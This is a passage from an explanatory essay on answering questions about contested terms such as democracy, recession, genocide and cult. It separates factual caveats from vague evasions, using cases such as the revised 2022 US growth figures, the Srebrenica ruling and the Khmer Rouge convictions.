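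Excluded people can deserve a caveat even when the verdict isn't in doubt. If someone asks whether the United States is a democracy, "Yes, although people in Puerto Rico have no vote in Congress or for president" states the exclusion as a fact. "It depends on your perspective" is vaguer and doesn't help Puerto Ricans. A model can't list every excluded group in every answer, so it has to select the exclusions that matter to the question and the person asking, and it will sometimes choose wrongly.

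Evasions can also wrong people. A North Korean exile who reads that the country may or may not be a democracy, depending on the definition, has reason to feel that the answer gives more weight to the government's claims than to the exile's experience.

### Recession

Economists have published rules for deciding when an economy is in recession. The popular rule of thumb is two consecutive quarters of falling output. In the United States, economists usually defer to a committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research. The committee looks for a significant decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, using data on jobs, incomes and spending as well as output.

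The two-quarter rule and the committee's judgment usually match, but they seemed to differ for the first half of 2022. Output fell in both quarters on the figures then available, while the wider data Axios (2024) describes didn't point to a recession. The word "recession" mattered politically, with congressional elections due that November. A good answer that autumn would have been: "Current figures meet the two-quarter rule for a recession, but the committee that usually decides hasn't declared one, and employment is still growing."

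That reply names both rules and gives the result under each. Its most important phrase turned out to be "on current figures". In September 2024, BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), from the government agency that measures output, revised the second quarter of 2022 from a decline at an annual rate of 0.6% to growth of 0.3%. That left only one quarter of contraction, so 2022 no longer met the two-quarter rule for a recession. A model that still says the answer for 2022 depends on the definition is repeating a caveat that no longer applies.

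The revision also shows how little room the rule leaves for error in the data. From 2019 to 2023, quarterly figures were revised by an average of 0.3 percentage points, up or down. The original second-quarter figure was only 0.6 points below zero, and its revision was three times the average. A figure that close to zero should have made anyone cautious about the rule's result, whatever they thought of the rule.

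Recession is easier to judge than democracy in one way, because the United States has a committee that decides when recessions begin and most economists accept its decisions. But the committee can be slow, and only in December 2008 did it announce that a recession had begun a year earlier. Someone who asks whether the economy is in recession now can't wait that long, so the model should report what the latest figures show and say that the committee hasn't ruled, without treating that as a "no".

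### Genocide

Genocide has a legal definition, and courts apply it. The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five kinds of act, including killing members of a group and preventing births within it. These acts are genocide if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. But no organisation rates every conflict each year as V-Dem and Freedom House rate governments. Courts hear only a few cases, often many years after the events, and they may disagree with historians about what counts as proof.

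Some cases are settled even when the concept is contested. The Holocaust and the killing of Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994 were genocides, and an AI answer should include that fact without debating the definition.

In many other cases, the dispute is about intent. In 2007, the International Court of Justice ruled that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, where they killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys in 1995. It accepted that there were mass killings elsewhere in the Bosnian war, but didn't find proof of intent to destroy the group. That finding is the right caveat for an answer about those other killings. "It depends on how you define genocide" would be the wrong one, because the court used the same definition throughout.

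The standard of proof matters too. The court infers intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. A historian who thinks genocidal intent was the most likely explanation could call something genocide, while a judge who reads the evidence the same way could decline to because the court requires stronger proof.

The definition of genocide does matter in Cambodia's case. In 2018, a UN-backed court convicted two Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide against ethnic Vietnamese, and one of them of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim minority. Most of the regime's victims came from the Khmer majority, and many died because the regime saw them as political enemies. The Genocide Convention doesn't protect political groups, though some scholars think a definition of genocide should. A good answer would give a plain "yes" for the two minorities, explain that whether the word applies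 to the Khmer victims depends on whether political groups count, and add that the court convicted the leaders of crimes against humanity for other mass killings.

When no court has given a final judgment on a conflict, a model should start with what investigators have established about deaths, expulsions and destruction. It shouldn't call well-documented killings "alleged" merely because their legal classification is disputed. It can then identify the disputed element, usually intent, and report who has reached which conclusion. It should also state each body's standing, because an interim order from the International Court of Justice is not a finding that genocide has occurred, and a declaration by a rival government is weaker evidence than a detailed inquiry. The lack of a ruling doesn't mean that no genocide occurred, since courts may not have had the chance to decide.

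Comparing cases with different politics is an especially useful way to tell a caveat from an evasion. If a model reports an inquiry's finding as fact when it concerns an unpopular government, it should do the same for a comparable inquiry into a popular one. Survivors and accused nations both have a great deal at stake, and a vague answer helps neither, so the model should describe the evidence precisely.

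### Words without a body of judgments

Many contested words, such as "cult", have no regular measurement or court to settle how they apply. A model can still plainly call Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, a cult, because hardly anyone who uses the word would exclude it. For a small religious community with a demanding leader, a model has no independent verdicts to consult.

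The most useful reply then avoids the word and addresses the features that lead people to use it. Can members leave without losing their families or their savings? Does the leader control whom they marry or speak to? Has anyone investigated reports of abuse, and what did they find? A worried parent can do more with answers to these questions than with a label. If the parent still wants a verdict, the model can give a conditional one, such as "If you mean a group that punishes people for leaving, the court records suggest that this is one."

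The model should also make clear that it is applying the criteria itself. When several research teams separately classify Norway as a democracy, their agreement is stronger evidence than one model's reasoning, however many definitions the model tries. The model shouldn't write "experts consider" when no experts have examined the group, or count newspaper articles for and against as if they were votes. If the evidence is thin, it can say which missing fact would change its answer. A good reply about Botswana in 2023 could have included this.
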